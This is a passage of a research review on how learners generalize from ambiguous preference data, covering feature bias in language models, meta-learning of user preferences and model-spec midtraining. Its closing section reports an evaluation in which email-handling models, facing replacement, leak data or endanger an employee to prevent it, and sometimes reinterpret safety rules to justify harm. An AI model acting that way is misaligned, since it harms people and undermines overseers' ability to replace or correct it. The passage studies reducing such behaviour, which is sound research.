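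*Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning* (Qiu and Leong, 2026) compares 24 children aged five to seven with an image network on the same learning task. Each learner received six pairs of objects, with one, three or all six pairs labelled, and then had to identify new members of the category. The category depended on size, shape or surface pattern. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the pairs were easy to compare.

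| Category defined by | Children, one labelled pair | Network, one labelled pair | Children, six labelled pairs | Network, six labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 69 | 91 | 100 | 90 |
| Shape | 100 | 53 | 96 | 80 |
| Pattern | 100 | 68 | 100 | 90 |

With little labelling, children did better on shape than on size, while the network did better on size. When the pairs were harder to compare, the children's scores on size fell to between 48 and 62 percent but stayed at 79 percent or more on shape. The network scored 100 percent on size and never more than 60 percent on shape.

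The network and the children were not compared on equal terms. The network received information about whether the objects in each unlabelled pair belonged together, while the children heard only "Look at these!" The children were also scored only on the share of category members they found, so including objects that didn't belong did not lower their score, whereas the network's score covered both kinds of object. These differences are less likely to explain the opposite ordering of size and shape, which suggests that a dimension that is obvious to people may be difficult for a network, and vice versa.

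### Representing a feature and relying on it

A network can represent a feature without relying on it. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured representation and reliance separately in RoBERTa, a language model. They trained twelve versions on between 1 million and 1 billion words of text and compared them with the public version, which was trained on about 30 billion.

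The researchers first fine-tuned the models to sort sentences by a single feature, to check whether the models represented it. A grammatical feature might be whether the main verb ended in "-ing", and a surface feature whether the sentence contained "the". Most of the models passed, including many trained on little text. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on ambiguous sentences, where every "-ing" sentence also contained "the" and no other sentence did. Finally, they tested each model on sentences that had only one of the two features, to see which feature it had adopted.

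The versions trained on up to a billion words mostly followed surface features. Only the public version showed a consistent preference for grammatical features, and even it often followed surface features. The models had learned to represent grammatical features long before they learned to favour them. Similarly, a language model may be able to tell whether an email misleads someone but still judge it by its length. Warstadt and colleagues expect models to need even more data to favour features that combine grammar, meaning and knowledge of the world, and whether an email is misleading is such a feature.

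Besides the amount of training text, a model's architecture and the kind of text can affect which features it favours. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), a report on training language models with limited text, found that most models favoured surface features on the same test, but an altered architecture called ELC-BERT strongly favoured grammatical ones, sometimes more than Llama 2 did. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) cites a 2023 finding by Mueller and Linzen that training on speech addressed to children gave models a better bias for learning the hierarchical structure of sentences than standard text did.

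Later training can also shift the preference toward meaning. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) compared two versions of GPT-3 on prompts containing ambiguous examples. When the labels fitted both a sentence's sentiment and its length, both versions favoured sentiment. When the task involved pairs of texts, the original version tended to rely on shallow features, such as shared words, while the version trained to follow instructions tended to rely on meaning. The paper suggests that instruction training may have included similar tasks. If so, that version may have learned those tasks without acquiring a general preference for meaning.

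### Adding examples that separate the features

Language models are also sensitive to how easily they can extract a feature. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025), models learned facts about people in two languages. They transferred fewer facts between the languages when one was in capitals than when both were in lower case. The capitals made the languages easier to tell apart but left the facts the same, so the transfer fell because the language was easier to identify.

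*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) finds that reinforcement learning, which trains models to give answers that score highly, also favours features that are easier to extract. It builds on a 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues, who found that two things predict a feature's influence after fine-tuning: how easily the model can extract it after initial training, and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide for using it.

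A model may also use that evidence in an unintended way. In a further test by Cacioli, small language models learned the names of invented objects, with one group of names paired with shapes and another with textures. For the texture group, the models chose the right texture word at least 98 percent of the time when they saw the usual sentence pattern, but only 14 to 24 percent of the time when they saw the name alone. They may have been using the sentence pattern and ignoring the name, or falling back on shape words, which were right for the shape group.

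Developers can often change how frequently the training data separate two features. Warstadt and colleagues replaced 0.1, 0.3 or 1 percent of their ambiguous sentences with ones where only the grammatical feature fitted the label. Models trained on a billion words switched to the grammatical feature between 0.1 and 0.3 percent, and those trained on 10 or 100 million words switched between 0.3 and 1 percent. Models trained on a million words did not fully switch at any of these rates. In one task, which set irregular past-tense verbs against capitalized words, the public version needed only 10 such sentences in 10,000 to switch.

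So better initial training can greatly reduce the number of separating examples a model needs. But the researchers knew which two features to separate, and their labels contained no mistakes. Human comparisons are much noisier, and a developer may not know which feature has become a stand-in for the one that matters.

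## Meta-learning what people value from many sets of preferences

Meta-learning trains a model on many small learning problems so that it can learn a new one from little data. Each user's choices can serve as one such problem. By learning to predict each user's later choices from a few of their early ones, across many users, a model could learn which dimensions usually explain people's choices. The developer doesn't need to know in advance which features to separate.

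### Adapting to a user and improving the start

The best-known method is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Chelsea Finn and colleagues introduced in 2017. It divides each user's comparisons into an adaptation set and a held-out set, and training alternates between two steps. The inner step begins from shared parameters θ and adapts them to one user:

θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ, adaptation set).

L measures how badly the model predicts the user's choices, ∇L is the direction in which changing the parameters would increase that error fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The outer step checks each adapted model on the same user's held-out comparisons and changes the shared starting point:

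θ ← θ − β∇ Σ L(θ′, held-out set).

The sum runs over users, β is another step size, and the gradient is with respect to θ, not θ′. Meta-learning finds parameters that predict each user's choices well after a small change, whereas ordinary training on everyone's choices finds parameters that predict well on average.

Take the email drafts again, with invented numbers and only two dimensions, honesty and shortness. The model predicts how strongly a user prefers one draft to another as

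Σ w_d g_d Δx_d,

where Δx_d is, as before, the drafts' difference on dimension d. The inner step adapts the weights w_d to the user. The gains g_d are common to all users, and only the outer step changes them. The weights start at 0 and the gains at 1, η is 0.5, and the error is half the squared difference between the predicted and actual preference.

Ana prefers an honest draft to a misleading one by 1, whatever their lengths. Ben wants to mislead his clients and prefers a misleading draft by 1. Each has one comparison in the adaptation set, between a short honest draft and a long misleading one. After one inner step, the model's weights for Ana are 0.5 on both honesty and shortness, and its weights for Ben are −0.5 on both. The held-out pair is a long honest draft and a short misleading one. The weights cancel out, so the model wrongly predicts that both users will be indifferent.

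The outer step then adjusts the gains. Each gain affects the prediction twice, because it scales the inner step and then multiplies the adapted weight. The model's prediction for Ana's held-out pair is 0.5(g_h² − g_s²), and its prediction for Ben's is the negative of that. Raising the gain on honesty and lowering the gain on shortness reduces the error for both of them, even though they want opposite things. With β at 0.1, one outer step changes the gains to 1.2 and 0.8 and the predictions to 0.4 and −0.4. If the outer step repeats in small increments until the error is gone, the squared gains end up at about 2.41 for honesty and 0.41 for shortness. One ambiguous choice from a new user then counts almost six times as much toward honesty as toward shortness.

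The squared gains play the same role as the variances τ² in the Bayesian model of choices, because they show that honesty matters but not in which direction. The starting weights show the usual direction. Ana and Ben shift these weights by equal amounts in opposite directions, but if most users resembled Ana, the outer step would also raise the starting weight on honesty.

If the held-out pair had repeated the contrast in the adaptation set, the adapted model would have predicted both users' choices perfectly, and the outer step would have changed nothing. Like the Bayesian model, meta-learning therefore needs comparisons that separate honesty from shortness. But the developer doesn't have to label these comparisons or know which features they separate, and a new user doesn't have to supply any.

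### A starting point as a prior

Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, showed that MAML can be understood as inference in a hierarchical Bayesian model. The starting point acts as a prior because the inner step stops early. For a single weight with squared error, the value after k steps is

w_k = θ + (1 − (1 − η)^k)(y − θ),

where θ is the starting value and y is the value that fits the user's data best. With θ = 0, y = 1 and η = 0.1, five steps take the weight to 0.41, which is a compromise between the start and the data. A Bayesian learner would reach the same compromise from one observation if its prior variance were about 0.7 times the noise variance. After 50 steps the weight is 0.995, and the start hardly matters any more.

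The correspondence is exact only in simple cases. Xu, Ratner and colleagues explain in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that for a linear model with quadratic error, the prior is a normal distribution centred on the starting point. Its spread depends on the number and size of the steps and the curvature of the error. They call this a coarse approximation for a deep network.

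Other meta-learning methods adapt to a user without changing the network's parameters. The network receives the user's earlier comparisons as input alongside the new pair, and it learns during training how to use them. This is more flexible than adapting by gradient steps, since the network could learn a rule that no gradient step would follow, such as giving a user's most recent choices more weight. But the rule may work only for users like those in training, while a gradient step at least moves the model toward the new user's actual choices.

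### Building in a prior chosen beforehand

Developers may want to choose a model's prior instead of leaving it to whatever the training users have in common. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2023) tests a way to do this on formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule, such as "one or more copies of AB". McCoy and Griffiths started with a Bayesian model that assigns higher probability to languages with shorter definitions. They then sampled many languages from it and used MAML to train a neural network to learn each one from a few strings.

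The network then had to learn 56 languages that the researchers had kept out of this training. It needed nearly as few examples as a Bayesian learner designed for the task, while an identical network without the meta-learning needed about ten times as many. The meta-trained network was also much faster, taking at most two and a half minutes per language, compared with one minute to seven days for the Bayesian learner.

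Well and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, object that the network acquired a good starting point rather than a prior. A Bayesian learner keeps weighing its prior against the data however long it runs. McCoy and Griffiths trained their network on each new language for only 6 to 15 passes through small training sets. When Well and colleagues trained it for longer, it began to memorize the strings it had seen and became worse at predicting new ones.

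They also question the original measure of success, which considered only the 25 most common strings in each language. In one language, each string is some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 training strings, the network scored perfectly on the original measure, but it could predict where a string should end only for strings with up to 38 As. The Bayesian learner had found the rule and could handle any number.

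The tenfold saving in examples is real whatever its cause is called, so the criticism matters more for how long the benefit lasts. In the single-weight example, the starting point had almost no influence after 50 steps. A preference model with a good starting point could likewise lose its bias toward honesty if a developer fine-tuned it for too long on one user's ambiguous choices. The right number of steps may also differ from the number used in meta-training. Xu and colleagues trained with a single inner step but found that performance on new tasks kept improving for up to 20 steps.

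### Inferring goals from demonstrations

Much of the early work on meta-learning people's goals used demonstrations instead of comparisons. Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone wants from what they do. It has the same difficulty as learning from one email choice, because many goals can explain a single demonstration. Xu and colleagues applied MAML to inverse reinforcement learning. In one set of tasks, an agent in a simple game world had to reach one of three objects, avoid the other two and preferably walk on dirt instead of grass. The objects came from a collection of 100, which gave 161,700 possible combinations.

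After adapting to a few demonstrations, the model had to guide an agent through a new layout of the same objects. It had to recognize the goal by its appearance rather than its earlier location, so a model that had memorized the demonstrated route would fail. The meta-learned model did better than the alternatives when it had few demonstrations, including with objects it had never seen in training. Only a model trained from scratch caught up, after about 20 demonstrations. Two meta-learners that adapted by reading the demonstrations did well in the original layout but poorly in the new one.

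This experiment is the closest to the children's naming task among those on learning goals. The model had learned that an object's appearance can identify the goal, and it used this to pick out a new object from little evidence. But the designers had built every task so that appearance could identify the goal, and they assumed new tasks would come from the same distribution.

A second set of tasks took place in simulated houses, where the agent saw each room from its own viewpoint. After five demonstrations of a new task in a familiar house, the meta-learned model successfully fetched an object and took it somewhere else 52 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for a model trained from scratch. A model that had first trained on all the earlier tasks in the ordinary way reached only 37 percent, so the extra data made it worse. In unfamiliar houses, the three figures were 56, 48 and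 38 percent. Averaging over tasks with different goals gave the model a poor starting point, and developers may face the same problem if they train one preference model on the pooled choices of users who disagree.

In *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019) used a network that summarizes a task from one demonstration as a short list of numbers. The training demonstrations came from a mixture of tasks and weren't labeled by task. In one test, the demonstration showed how to get around a barrier to a target in a maze, and the researchers then moved the barrier to the other side. Agents that had learned to imitate the demonstration kept going the old way and scored about −29, while an expert scored −5.4. An agent that was trained again in the new maze, using the goal inferred from the demonstration, scored −9.0.

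The moved barrier works like a cue-conflict test, because copying the demonstrated route and reaching the demonstrated goal now require different actions. Similarly, an assistant that learned the goal behind an email, such as telling the client the truth, could achieve it in a phone call. However, the goal in the maze was a position, and the training tasks all differed in that position, so the model did not have to discover which of many dimensions people care about.

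### Twenty times less feedback

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, applied MAML to comparisons between short clips of robot behaviour. The strongest earlier method needed up to tens of thousands of comparisons per task, including 25,000 to teach a simulated arm to open a drawer. They trained a preference model on ten tasks and tested it on six new ones, such as closing a window. The robot learned almost all of the new tasks, with a success rate near 100 percent, from a twentieth of the feedback used by the earlier method. The earlier method learned nothing useful from so little feedback.

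Whenever new comparisons arrived, Hejna and Sadigh reset the preference model to its meta-learned starting point and adapted it again using all the comparisons so far. This worked better than continuing to train the latest version with ordinary updates.

For nearly all these comparisons, the researchers computed the "preferred" clip from the task's known objective instead of asking a person. They also ran smaller tests with people, who answered around a hundred questions or fewer. The questions that were most informative in theory often showed two clips that looked identical to a person, so the researchers let people skip questions and chose more pairs at random. With these changes, people could teach the robot arm to close a window, which they could not do with the earlier method. In another test, a physical arm trained in simulation stopped about 6 centimetres from each of two new targets,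 while one trained with the earlier method stopped 10 and 13 centimetres away.

The saving alone could come from faster adaptation to tasks like those in training, but there is a hint that the meta-learned model also learned a bias toward a dimension that usually matters in household tasks. It encouraged the robot to interact with objects, which made the robot's behaviour easier for people to judge. This bias seems to have got in the way when the task was closing a door. The model encouraged the arm to grasp the handle first, although the arm didn't need to and could have just slammed into the door. Hejna and Sadigh give this task as a case where the earlier training constrained the model too much.

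### Finding a person among known tasks

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Adaptation from Human Feedback via Preference-Order-Preserving Task Embedding* (Xu and Zhu, 2025) presents a method that adapts without gradient steps. The method learns a map on which each task is a point. Task 0 must be closer to task 1 than to task 2 exactly when someone who wants task 0 done would prefer the best behaviour for task 1 to the best behaviour for task 2.

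If emails worked this way, each user would be a point on the map. To locate a new user, the system would show them two emails, each ideal for a different known type of user, and ask which they prefer. Their answer would show which type they were closer to. The method chooses each question to split the remaining candidates as evenly as possible. If the answers contain no mistakes, each one roughly halves the candidates, so ten answers could in principle narrow 1,000 candidates down to one.

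Xu and Zhu tested the method on simulated running robots and a robot arm, with up to ten questions per task, and report a substantial improvement over earlier methods. They also prove that the search converges on the right point if the answers are accurate and new tasks follow the same distribution as the training tasks. Training requires knowing each task's true objective, which is easy to arrange for robots but not for people.

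The method can therefore quickly learn where a new person falls on the dimensions that varied among the training users, but it can't add new dimensions. If the training users differed only in their taste for length and formality, ten questions about emails would pinpoint a new user's taste in both but reveal nothing about how much they value honesty.

### Preference models for individual users

*One Adapts to Any* applies MAML to comparisons that people made between the answers of language models. In this work, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) introduce Meta Reward Modeling, which gives each user a preference model of the form

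r_u(x, y) = Σ w_{u,k} φ_k(x, y).

Here x is the request and y the answer. All users share the base functions φ_k, which each score an answer in a different way. Each user u has their own weights w_{u,k}. As in the example with Ana and Ben, the inner step adapts only the weights, and the outer step changes both the starting weights and the shared functions. The main experiments used two base functions, and adding more brought no noticeable gain.

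The outer step also gives more weight to users whose held-out choices the adapted model predicts badly. It multiplies each user's loss L_u by

1 / (1 + e^(−(L_u − τ)/γ)),

where τ is a threshold near the middle of the users' losses and γ controls how sharply the weighting changes around it. (This τ has nothing to do with the variances τ².) If τ is 0.65 and γ is 0.5, the method multiplies a loss of 0.9 by 0.62 and a loss of 0.4 by 0.38. The aim is to keep a majority with ordinary tastes from determining the starting point alone. But a user can also be hard to predict because their choices are inconsistent, and giving such a user more weight mostly adds noise.

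Cai and colleagues tested the method on PRISM, with 1,287 users who had about six conversations each, and on a dataset in which 40 people compared summaries of Reddit posts. They trained on half the users and adapted to the other half. The table shows the percentage of the new users' choices that each model predicted correctly. All three models use the same underlying representation of the text. The Reddit figures are for training with 100 comparisons per user.

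| Preference model | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 64.2 | 67.8 |
| Separate weights for each user, without meta-learning | 63.1 | 68.6 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9 | 69.0 |

The second row shows why meta-learning is attractive. On PRISM, fitting weights to each user's few choices without a good starting point did worse than using one model for everyone. But meta-learning improved on that single model by only about one percentage point. A newer text representation raised the scores to 65.2 and 69.6, so part of the main reported gain comes from the representation rather than meta-learning.

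The weighting of hard-to-learn users had an even smaller effect. On PRISM, it raised accuracy for new users from 64.5 to 64.9 percent overall, and from 37.2 to 37.9 percent for the tenth of users with the worst results. That last group scored below the 50 percent expected from guessing partly because it was selected for low scores, and when each user has only a few test comparisons, some will score very low by bad luck.

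These results show slightly better adaptation to new users who resemble the old ones, but not that the base functions measure value-relevant dimensions. A function that scored an answer's length could also help predict choices if users differed in how long they like answers to be. A cue-conflict test would be more informative. Cai and colleagues warn that a model that learns from a few choices may pick up shortcuts that fit those choices but miss what the user wants.

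### Judging similarity as people do

A learner's judgements of which options are similar also determine how it generalizes. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether learners whose similarity judgements match people's are better at learning what people value. They wrote descriptions of 50 actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper". One group rated how similar the actions were, and another rated each action from 0 to 100 on ten scales, including morality, honesty, fairness and compassion.

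Simple learning agents then tried to choose actions with high ratings on one scale. At each of 1,000 turns, an agent chose from ten actions and received a score close to the average human rating. It predicted the scores of other actions from their similarity to those it had tried, using similarity judgements from one of 20 language models. The agent could try only half the actions while learning, and later had to choose among the other half without further feedback.

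Agents with more human-like similarity judgements generally chose better among the new actions. The correlation between human-likeness and average score was 0.63 for morality, 0.41 for honesty and 0.35 for fairness. It was higher (0.77 for morality) when Wynn and colleagues counted only similarities between the actions used for learning and the new ones, since agents use these to apply what they learned to the new actions.

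A control experiment compared an agent that used people's similarity ratings with one that treated actions as similar if their descriptions were about equally long. For the second agent, stealing a quarter was similar to wearing a scary costume to a costume party. The table gives the results for new actions, where a "bad" choice is one with a rating below 50.

| What the agent had to learn | Average score, human similarity | Average score, length similarity | Bad choices in 1,000, human | Bad choices in 1,000, length |
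|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 71.3 | 51.6 | 18 | 438 |
| Honesty | 71.9 | 47.9 | 75 | 547 |
| Fairness | 85.4 | 51.1 | 3 | 430 |
| Compassion | 57.5 | 39.6 | 410 | 562 |

So the same feedback led to very different behaviour depending on which differences the agent treated as important. The human ratings had no such general advantage when the score depended on length. In that case, the agent with length-based similarity did better during learning, though neither agent generalized well to new actions.

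The evidence that human-like similarity makes learning *safer* is less consistent. Agents with more human-like judgements made slightly fewer bad choices while learning about honesty, but slightly more while learning about morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty. Wynn and colleagues explain that the extra bad choices were just below the cut-off of 50, and that these agents avoided the worst actions more often. Human-like similarity also didn't help agents generalize about how difficult an action was, perhaps because difficulty depends so much on the person. Its benefits may not carry over to personal preferences either, since the experiment averaged the ratings of 20 people.

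Wynn and colleagues supplied the similarity judgements and kept them fixed, so the experiment shows that a suitable bias helps but not that training can produce one. The comparison may also be somewhat circular, because people rating the similarity of two actions may consider whether both are wrong, and their ratings would then already contain some of the moral information the agent has to learn. The benefit also shrank in more capable systems. When nine large language models played the same game by reading the past scores, most averaged less than one immoral choice, and the correlation between how human-like a model's similarity judgements were and its score fell to 0.1.

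### From simpler agents to people

Researchers can create unlimited training problems with simulated robots or simulated users, but real people contradict themselves, and what matters to them changes with the context. A model could become very good at inferring the goals of these simpler agents without learning anything that applies to people.

Language offers some evidence against this worry. McCoy and Griffiths took the network that had practised on artificial languages and trained it on 8.5 million words of parents' speech to their children. It learned some aspects of English better than a standard network did, including recursion, in which a phrase contains another phrase of the same kind. Practice on very simple problems had helped with a real, much messier one. But the artificial languages used building blocks inspired by natural language. Simulated users would similarly need to care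 about the kinds of things people care about, and the designer would have to know what those are. The written task descriptions suggested in Short's review might supply some dimensions that a designer forgot.

Hejna and Sadigh's preference model worked in tests with people even though it had been trained without human comparisons, but those people were teaching it simple tasks with clear goals. They expect training from scratch to work better than adapting the model when a new task is very unlike the ones it was trained on.

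A wrong bias needn't be permanent, however. Suppose the simulated users cared only about shortness. The squared gains in the email example would then be 0.41 for honesty and 2.41 for shortness. When Ana picks the short honest draft, one inner step gives her a weight of 0.21 on honesty and 1.21 on shortness, which is badly wrong. If the adaptation set also includes her choice of a long honest draft over a short misleading one, the first step gives weights of 0.41 on honesty and 0 on shortness, and after three steps the weight on honesty is 0.80. The wrong bias slows the learning, and Ana's values can still be learned only because one of her choices separates honesty from shortness.

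Meta-learning can also help a preference model tell answers apart when they begin to differ from those in its training data. *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning* (2025) describes a method that trains the model to distinguish more sharply between new answers while preserving its original preferences. This addresses a real weakness, but the model could still distinguish answers by the wrong feature. If it had learned to reward length, the method might only make it better at finding the longer answer.

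Cai and colleagues trained on real people's choices, which avoids the differences between simulated and human users. But the training users and the new users came from the same dataset, either PRISM or the Reddit ratings, and faced the same kind of task, so the results don't show whether learning carries over to a different kind of choice. To test this for a bias toward honesty, a developer could meta-train a model on choices between emails, references and adverts, then adapt it to a user with a few of that user's choices between software agents' reports, none of which separate honesty from length. Held-out pairs of reports that do separate them would show whether the bias carried over to a kind of choice absent from meta-training.

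## Training language models to work out what a choice was about

A preference model only scores answers, but an assistant has to write them. A language model can read a user's earlier choices in its prompt and act on them, so developers can try to train the assistant itself to do this well. One approach has the model practice inferring the preferences of many different users. Another tells the model which consideration a set of choices served. Both can help a model generalize from ambiguous choices, but it may also learn to state the right reason while choosing on some other basis.

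### Practice with invented users

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *FSPO* (few-shot preference optimization), applied meta-learning to a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B. In each training example, the model reads several choices by one user and then a new question with two possible answers. Training makes the answer this user prefers more likely and the other less likely. Like other meta-learners that read a user's choices as input, the model adapts to a new user without changing its weights. Each choice carries at most one bit of information, so eight choices can distinguish no more than 2⁸, or 256, kinds of user.

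Comparisons sorted by user are scarce, so the researchers generated more than a million with language models. For everyday questions, they created 1,500 personas from combinations of age, gender and region. One was a family-oriented 30-year-old Californian who loves to travel. A language model then chose between pairs of answers as each persona would.

The answers had to vary, because a choice between two nearly identical answers reveals little about the person choosing. A language model asked the same question several times tends to give similar answers, so the researchers first asked for different viewpoints, such as learning to cook from a video, a recipe book or a class. They then had several models write answers from each viewpoint. This reduced the average similarity between answers from 0.94 to 0.71, where identical answers score 1.

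The users also had to be consistent, because meta-learning works only if a user's earlier choices help predict later ones. If a persona says nothing about diet, the model playing it may choose a vegan cake in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next. So when a persona did not settle a choice, a model picked an answer at random and added a detail to the persona so that later choices would agree. This cut the average uncertainty about a persona's choice from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, where a coin flip has 0.69. Singh and colleagues also regenerated data when users disagreed with one another too much, so that learning about one user would help with others.

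A judge model, given each persona, then compared the trained model's answers with those of the original Llama model. The table shows how often the judge preferred each listed model's answer.

| Model | Win rate against the original model (%) |
|---|---|
| Original model, with the user's choices in the prompt | 63.2 |
| Ordinary preference training | 72.4 |
| FSPO | 82.6 |
| FSPO, writing a description of the user first | 90.3 |
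| Original model, with the true persona in the prompt | 90.9 |

Ordinary preference training apparently did not use the user's earlier choices, yet it produced about two-thirds of FSPO's improvement over the original model. Much of the gain therefore came from writing answers that most personas liked. The model did considerably better when it described the user before answering, almost as well as a model given the true persona.

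In a test, 50 real people preferred FSPO's answers to the original model's 68 percent of the time, and to those of a model fine-tuned on varied answers 72 percent of the time. So training with invented users helped with real ones. But neither comparison model had ordinary preference training on the same data, so the test can't show how much of the advantage came from inferring individual tastes.

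The questions were about topics such as hobbies and travel. Singh and colleagues left value-based preferences out of their main experiments, partly because adapting to users' political or moral views could reinforce those views. They do report a benefit on PRISM, which covers contested values.

### Imitating a Bayesian assistant

In *FSPO*, the model had to find its own way to learn from choices. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) instead trained models to imitate an assistant that learns from choices optimally. The assistant recommends flights to simulated users, who give a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 to each of four features: departure time, duration, number of stops and price. A negative weight on price means the user prefers cheaper flights. This gives 624 possible users, excluding the one who gives every feature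 a weight of 0. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user chose.

The Bayesian assistant starts by treating all 624 users as equally likely. After each choice, it rules out those who would have chosen differently. It then averages the weights of the remaining users and recommends the flight that scores highest on those averages.

In a smaller version with only price and duration, there are 24 possible users. Suppose a user picks a cheap, short flight over an expensive, long one, and the flights differ equally on both features. Fourteen users could have made that choice, including those indifferent between the two flights. Their average weight is −0.36 on price and −0.36 on duration, so the assistant can't tell which feature mattered. If the user then picks a cheap, long flight over an expensive, short one, eight possible users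 remain, with average weights of −0.81 on price and 0 on duration.

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned three language models on 6,240 five-round conversations. They trained one version of each model to imitate the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including its wrong guesses, and another to imitate an "oracle" that always recommended the flight the user wanted. They then tested the models, without further training, on new flights, on hotels and on a simulated shop with real products. The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations after five rounds.

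| Task | Model | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 61 | 76 | 81 |
| Flights | Llama 3 8B | 38 | 62 | 75 | 81 |
| Flights | Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 53 | 68 | 81 |
| Hotels | Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 53 | 66 | 81 |
| Hotels | Llama 3 8B | 41 | 56 | 65 | 81 |
| Hotels | Qwen 2.5 7B | 36 | 48 | 59 | 81 |
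| Shopping | Gemma 2 9B | 54 | 61 | 73 | 84 |
| Shopping | Llama 3 8B | 59 | 63 | 70 | 82 |
| Shopping | Qwen 2.5 7B | 43 | 66 | 69 | 81 |

The upper bound for flights and hotels is the Bayesian assistant's score. For shopping, where the possible preferences are too varied to list, the upper bound is the score of the same model trained directly on shopping.

Before training, the models did little better on flights than the 33 percent they would get by guessing. They learned more from imitating the Bayesian assistant's educated guesses than from imitating the oracle's correct answers. A likely reason is that the oracle's first recommendation depends on preferences the conversation hasn't yet revealed, so a model can't learn how to arrive at it. The Bayesian assistant's recommendations depend only on information the model also has.

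Training on flights also improved the models' performance on shopping, even though a shopper might want a machine-washable shirt or a bed with drawers, which have little to do with flight times. It closed between 48 and 68 percent of the gap between each original model and the version trained on shopping. For Qwen, though, training on correct answers also produced most of that gain.

Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people to state their preferences and then choose flights. The original models were fairly accurate from the start, probably because most people want cheap flights, but only the trained models improved as they saw more choices. Every system was less accurate than with simulated users, since people's choices often contradicted their stated preferences. The models that had imitated the Bayesian assistant handled these inconsistencies better than the assistant did.

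These models learned how to find out what matters to a user, which is different from learning what usually matters. The Bayesian assistant gave every combination of weights the same prior probability, so its recommendations gave no sign that price matters more often than the number of stops. It would divide the credit for choosing the short, honest email equally between honesty and brevity, as it did between price and duration. A teacher with the equivalent of a shape bias would assign a high prior probability to a large weight on honesty. The personas in *FSPO* may reflect priors of this kind, but those would come from the language models that wrote and played them.

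### The same choices with different explanations

Developers can also state the expectation in words. Some companies publish a model spec or constitution, a document that describes how their models should behave and why. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on many synthetic documents discussing such a spec before training them on examples of the desired behaviour. Training on the documents is called midtraining because it comes between a model's initial training and its fine-tuning.

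Their simplest experiment used preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. A person could have these preferences because they value affordable things, favour American things or just like those cheeses. The researchers wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by support for America. They midtrained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations.

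The two models generalized differently. The first favoured affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The result held on average over four training runs. The documents explained the values directly, so they might have produced these results without the cheese choices. But models trained only on the documents and general instruction data showed the values less strongly, so the choices also contributed.

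This is good evidence that an explanation can determine which value a model learns from ambiguous choices. But the generalization is first-order, since each model extended a single value to new subjects. Second-order generalization would require a model to use what it learned from many people's explained choices to interpret a new person's unexplained choice.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how long such an effect lasts once the choices stop being ambiguous. The models assigned trading voyages to crews in an invented world. Some models had read documents about a charter that assigns work by qualifications and by who has had the least work, without considering price. Others had read documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. All the models then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew.

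When the charter and profit favoured different crews, the largest model followed the charter 90 percent of the time after training on charter documents, and profit 92 percent of the time after training on profit documents. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones that contradicted the documents. Charter-following fell to 13 percent and profit-seeking to 46 percent.

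In one way this is how a learned bias should behave. The other 8,028 examples fit both motives equally well, so only the 164 contradictory ones help decide between them, and those all favour the same motive. A Bayesian learner would also abandon the bias unless its prior were extremely strong. But a bias is most useful when few examples separate the features, and then a few mislabelled comparisons could overturn it. Most conditions in this study had only one training run, though the sensitivity to contrary examples appeared in models of several sizes.

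Describing a rule also worked less well than demonstrating it. In another test, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on clear examples of following the charter, which covered five of its seven clauses. On the other two clauses, the largest model followed the charter 53 percent of the time if it had been given the charter documents and 19 percent if it had not. For a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37 and 26 percent. The benefit was even smaller when the documents described the two clauses without showing anyone apply them.

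### Explanations and behaviour in new situations

A more important test for an AI assistant is whether explanations learned in conversation affect what it does as an agent. Li and colleagues tested this by having a model handle a company's email. The model discovers that the company may replace it, and can try to prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The spec included an explanation of how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations with no tools or emails.

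Midtraining and fine-tuning together reduced harmful actions from 68 to 5 percent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 percent in Qwen3-32B. Neither stage did nearly as well alone. Fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning, without midtraining, reduced the rates only to 48 and 14 percent. With enough of those conversations, however, fine-tuning alone worked almost as well in Qwen3-32B, so midtraining may mainly reduce the number of examples a model needs.

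The researchers also compared three specs built on the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another explained the reasons for them, and a third added more detailed rules to match the second's length. Explanations and extra detail both reduced harmful actions, but explanations did more to stop models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such reasoning was 20 percent with the bare rules, 12 percent with the detailed rules and 2 percent with the explanations.

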